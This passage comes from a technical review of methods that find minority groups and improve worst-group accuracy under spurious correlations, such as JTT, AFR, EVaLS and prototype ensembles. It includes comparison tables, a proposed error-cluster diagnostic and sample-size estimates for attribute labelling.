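The method assumes that the two versions rely on the spurious attribute to different degrees. If so, they should agree on examples where the attribute and core features point to the same class, and disagree where the attribute and core features conflict. It doesn't matter which version relies on the attribute more. LaBonte and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model. JTT, by contrast, requires the early network to be the more biased one, which isn't the case on CivilComments.

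They also tested selecting examples at random or by the network's worst errors, and comparing the network with a copy in which random last-layer inputs were switched off (dropout). The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Examples used for the last layer | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All held-out data, class-balanced | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Random selection | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
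| Errors of the final network | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Errors of the early network | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Disagreement with the early network | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Selecting examples by disagreement with the early network gained 10 points on CelebA over class-balanced retraining while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. But random selection gained more than six of those points, so most of the improvement may come from adjusting the last layer only slightly. MultiNLI is better evidence that the selection matters, because random selection gained almost nothing there.

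Selecting errors lowered performance on CivilComments by 15 to 18 points. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that errors are often the most difficult or noisiest examples, whereas disagreements are the most uncertain. On MultiNLI, a last layer trained on the selected errors sometimes got none of them right, so the frozen features didn't contain the information needed to classify them.

### Low confidence in the correct class

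Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the choice between selected and unselected examples with a continuous weight. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data until it converges. They then record the probability $\hat p_i$ that it gives to the correct class of each example in the remaining 20%, and retrain the last layer with weights

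$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

The parameter $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature. At $\gamma=0$ the exponential is 1 for every example, so AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. As $\gamma$ grows, poorly predicted examples get more relative weight. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ has about 52 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p=0.95$.

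AFR assumes that a converged network is less confident on new minority examples than on new majority ones. This worked well on Waterbirds, where the four groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight at $\gamma=4.4$. If the paper lists the groups in its usual order, with the minority groups second and third, the log odds ratio is about 0.4 in the weighted data, compared with 5.9 in the training set.

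When $\gamma$ is above zero, the weights can also change the balance between classes. A class with lower average confidence gets more than an equal share of the weight, and under class imbalance that is usually the rare class. A gain from raising $\gamma$ may therefore come from this shift between classes rather than from a correction within them.

### Newer methods

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes EVaLS, a method that avoids group labels in tuning as well. EVaLS splits the validation data in two and, from one half, takes the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class. It then retrains the last layer on those examples. This selection makes the classes equal in size, and the high-loss examples should come disproportionately from minority groups.

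EVaLS uses the other half to choose $k$. It divides this half into two "environments" so that the relationship between the network's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them, then splits each environment by class. It uses the lowest accuracy on any of these parts in place of worst-group accuracy. EVaLS reached 85.3% on CelebA and 88.4% on Waterbirds.

Evidential alignment, the method of Ye and colleagues, estimates how uncertain a network is about each prediction. The last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k(x)$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the uncertainty is

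$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e_k(x)}.$$

A second round of class-balanced training gives weight 1 to correctly classified examples and weight $u(x)$ to misclassified ones. Both rounds train only the last layer, on half of the validation data. One can choose the settings using worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments.

The paper describes its weights as increasing the influence of uncertain errors. But $u(x)$ never exceeds 1, so an error never counts for more than a correct prediction, and a confident error counts for very little. A strong spurious correlation should produce confident errors, so the published formula doesn't readily explain the gain on CelebA. On CivilComments, the result is no better than the 80.4% from class-balanced retraining.

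*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer with 15 classifiers, without trying to find minority examples. Each classifier has one prototype (a point in feature space) per class and favours the class with the nearest prototype. Each trains on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data, and a penalty pushes prototypes of the same class apart, in the hope that some will represent minority groups. The final prediction averages the outputs of all 15 classifiers.

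This raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA and from 66.5% to 70.9% on MultiNLI, but lowered it slightly on CivilComments, from 69.4% to 68.9%. The number of prototypes seems to explain little of the gain, since going from one prototype per class to 15 gave an average relative improvement of only 3.7% in worst-group accuracy across four datasets. To and colleagues say these results were obtained without group labels, but they also describe tuning by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which would require such labels.

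The newest signal is sensitivity to blur. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that a converged network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples individually, so its predictions on the minority examples are more fragile. He blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. He then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, sampling equally from the four resulting pseudo-groups.

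Blurring flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from a minority group. These counts imply that the pseudo-group weights lower the log odds ratio from 5.9 to about 2.6, so much of the correlation remains. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The evidence is one run on one dataset, with no matched comparison with other methods or with class balancing alone, even though the pseudo-group weights also balance the classes.

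In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026), Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues present a related method that sorts examples repeatedly instead of once. They build a tree that sends each example to an "easy" or a "hard" branch depending on whether the prediction was correct, then use the branches as labels for the next round. They report that the tree consistently isolated minority groups on five benchmarks.

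The table compares published worst-group accuracies in per cent. The studies used different held-out data and first-stage networks, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | Labels used for tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | 73.7 | 64.7 | none |
| JTT | 81.1 | 72.6 | groups |
| AFR | 82.0 | 73.4 | groups |
| SELF (disagreement with the early network) | 83.9 | 70.7 | groups |
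| EVaLS | 85.3 | not tested | classes |
| EVaLS, tuned with group labels | 84.6 | 75.1 | groups |
| Evidential alignment | 84.4 | 74.5 | classes |
| Prototype ensemble | 84.6 | 70.9 | probably groups |
| DFR (group labels also used for retraining) | 87.0 | 70.8 | groups |

### Do these signals identify a spurious correlation?

A method can improve worst-group accuracy without showing why it was low. Class imbalance alone produces errors that look like minority-group examples. In the earlier example, with a 9:1 imbalance and no spurious attribute, ERM misclassifies 53.9% of the rare class and 1.8% of the frequent class. The rare class makes up a tenth of the data but 77% of the errors, so giving the errors more weight mostly corrects the class imbalance.

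JTT can raise worst-group accuracy even when class imbalance causes most of the failure, so a gain from JTT is not reliable evidence of a spurious correlation. This happened on CheXpert in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, where JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4%. Resampling the classes raised it to 74.3%.

Mislabelled examples also have high loss. If annotators had marked 1% of CelebA's non-blond training pictures as blond, there would be about 1,400 mislabelled pictures, roughly the number of blond men in the training set. A good classifier would confidently predict non-blond for them, contradicting their labels, and AFR or JTT would then give them more weight. Blurred photographs and ambiguous sentences cause a similar problem. None of these signals can be used to determine whether an example is difficult because of its attribute or for some other reason.

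Results on MultiNLI provide some evidence that the signals identify more than rare classes. Its classes are equal in size, and most of the methods in the table still beat class-balanced retraining by 6 to 10 points. But nearly all of them used group labels for tuning, and Yang and colleagues found no gain from JTT on MultiNLI without such labels.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* provides the most direct test. For each class, it measured how much the minority group's share differed between its two environments. The average difference was 28.7 percentage points on datasets with a spurious correlation, but only 0.8 points in the rare class of CivilComments. Both groups in that class are large, so the algorithm could have separated them but didn't. Its split was apparently based on something other than identity terms.

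The differences were also small in two MultiNLI classes, at 1.1 and 1.9 points, but those results are harder to interpret. Pairs with a negation word make up only 2% to 3% of the entailment and neutral classes, so their share could differ by at most 4 to 6 points between two environments of equal size.

These tests required true group labels to check what the algorithm had found. The algorithm always returns two environments, whether or not they correspond to a spurious attribute, and the same is true of error sets and pseudo-groups. All three are best treated as lists of examples to inspect.

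### Checking clusters of errors within one class

With a small labelling effort, such a list can be used to diagnose the failure. The following procedure combines parts of the methods above and is a proposal, not an established test. It uses held-out data that has class labels and the same proportions as the training set.

1. Fit a class-balanced last layer to part of the data. This removes most of the errors that come from class frequency, so the remaining ones are more informative.
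2. Take the errors that this classifier makes on new examples of one class, and group them by the similarity of their features. Do the same for some correctly classified examples.
3. Look at the groups of errors. Set aside mislabelled examples and note any attribute that many of the others share, such as a land background.
4. Draw a fresh sample of errors and correct predictions from the same class. Label the attribute in each example without knowing which kind it is.
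5. Compare how common the attribute is in the two sets, then repeat the comparison in the other class.

The fresh sample matters because the attribute came from looking at the first set of errors, and almost any small collection of pictures has something in common. Checking the other class helps to separate the possible causes. As in the error tables, a pattern that reverses between the classes suggests a spurious correlation, and one that stays the same suggests attribute imbalance or a harder group.

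Prototypes may help with the third step. To and colleagues had ChatGPT describe the Waterbirds images nearest to each prototype, and it found consistent themes such as habitat and pose. But they offer this only as an exploratory result.

Labelling one spurious attribute doesn't rule out others. The EVaLS paper introduces an image set with two spurious attributes and tests DFR with labels for only one of them. When the unlabelled attribute matched the class 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 points lower than with labels for both. An analyst should therefore look for clusters again after correcting for the first attribute.

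### How many labels are needed

The number of attribute labels needed to detect an accuracy gap depends on the size of the gap and how rare the minority group is. Suppose the minority makes up 6% of a class, like blond men in CelebA, and the classifier gets 90% of the majority right. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times its standard error at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed in one class for that chance of detection.

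| Minority accuracy | Gap (points) | Labels, random sample | Labels, half errors and half correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 40 | 210 | 80 |
| 70% | 20 | 710 | 220 |
| 80% | 10 | 2,180 | 670 |

Labelling a random sample is inefficient because most of the labels go to majority examples that the classifier gets right. Labelling equal numbers of errors and correct predictions reduces the work by more than 60%. With a 40-point accuracy gap between the groups, about 24% of the errors would be minority examples, compared with 3% of the correct predictions. The smallest figures are rough because 40 correct predictions would include only one or two minority examples. It is safer to label 100 or more and use an exact test.

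The CelebA validation set has 3,056 blond people. With a 10-point gap, the classifier would make about 320 errors on them, slightly fewer than the 335 required in the last row. A 10-point gap is therefore close to the smallest this dataset can reveal, however many examples the analyst labels.

The two percentages also give an estimate of minority accuracy. If $A$ is the accuracy on the class, and the minority makes up a share $q_c$ of the correct predictions and $q_e$ of the errors, then

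$$A_{\text{minority}}=\frac{A\,q_c}{A\,q_c+(1-A)\,q_e}.$$

With $A=0.876$, $q_c=0.034$ and $q_e=0.241$, this gives 50%, as it should.

Measuring the correlation requires a random sample from each class, because oversampling errors would distort the counts. With 200 labels per class, CelebA would yield about 12 blond men, 188 blond women, 98 non-blond men and 102 non-blond women. The log odds ratio would be about 2.7 with a standard error of 0.33, so these 400 labels would be enough to establish a correlation this strong. Group-balanced retraining would need more, since there would be only about 12 blond men to train a last layer with 2,048 inputs.
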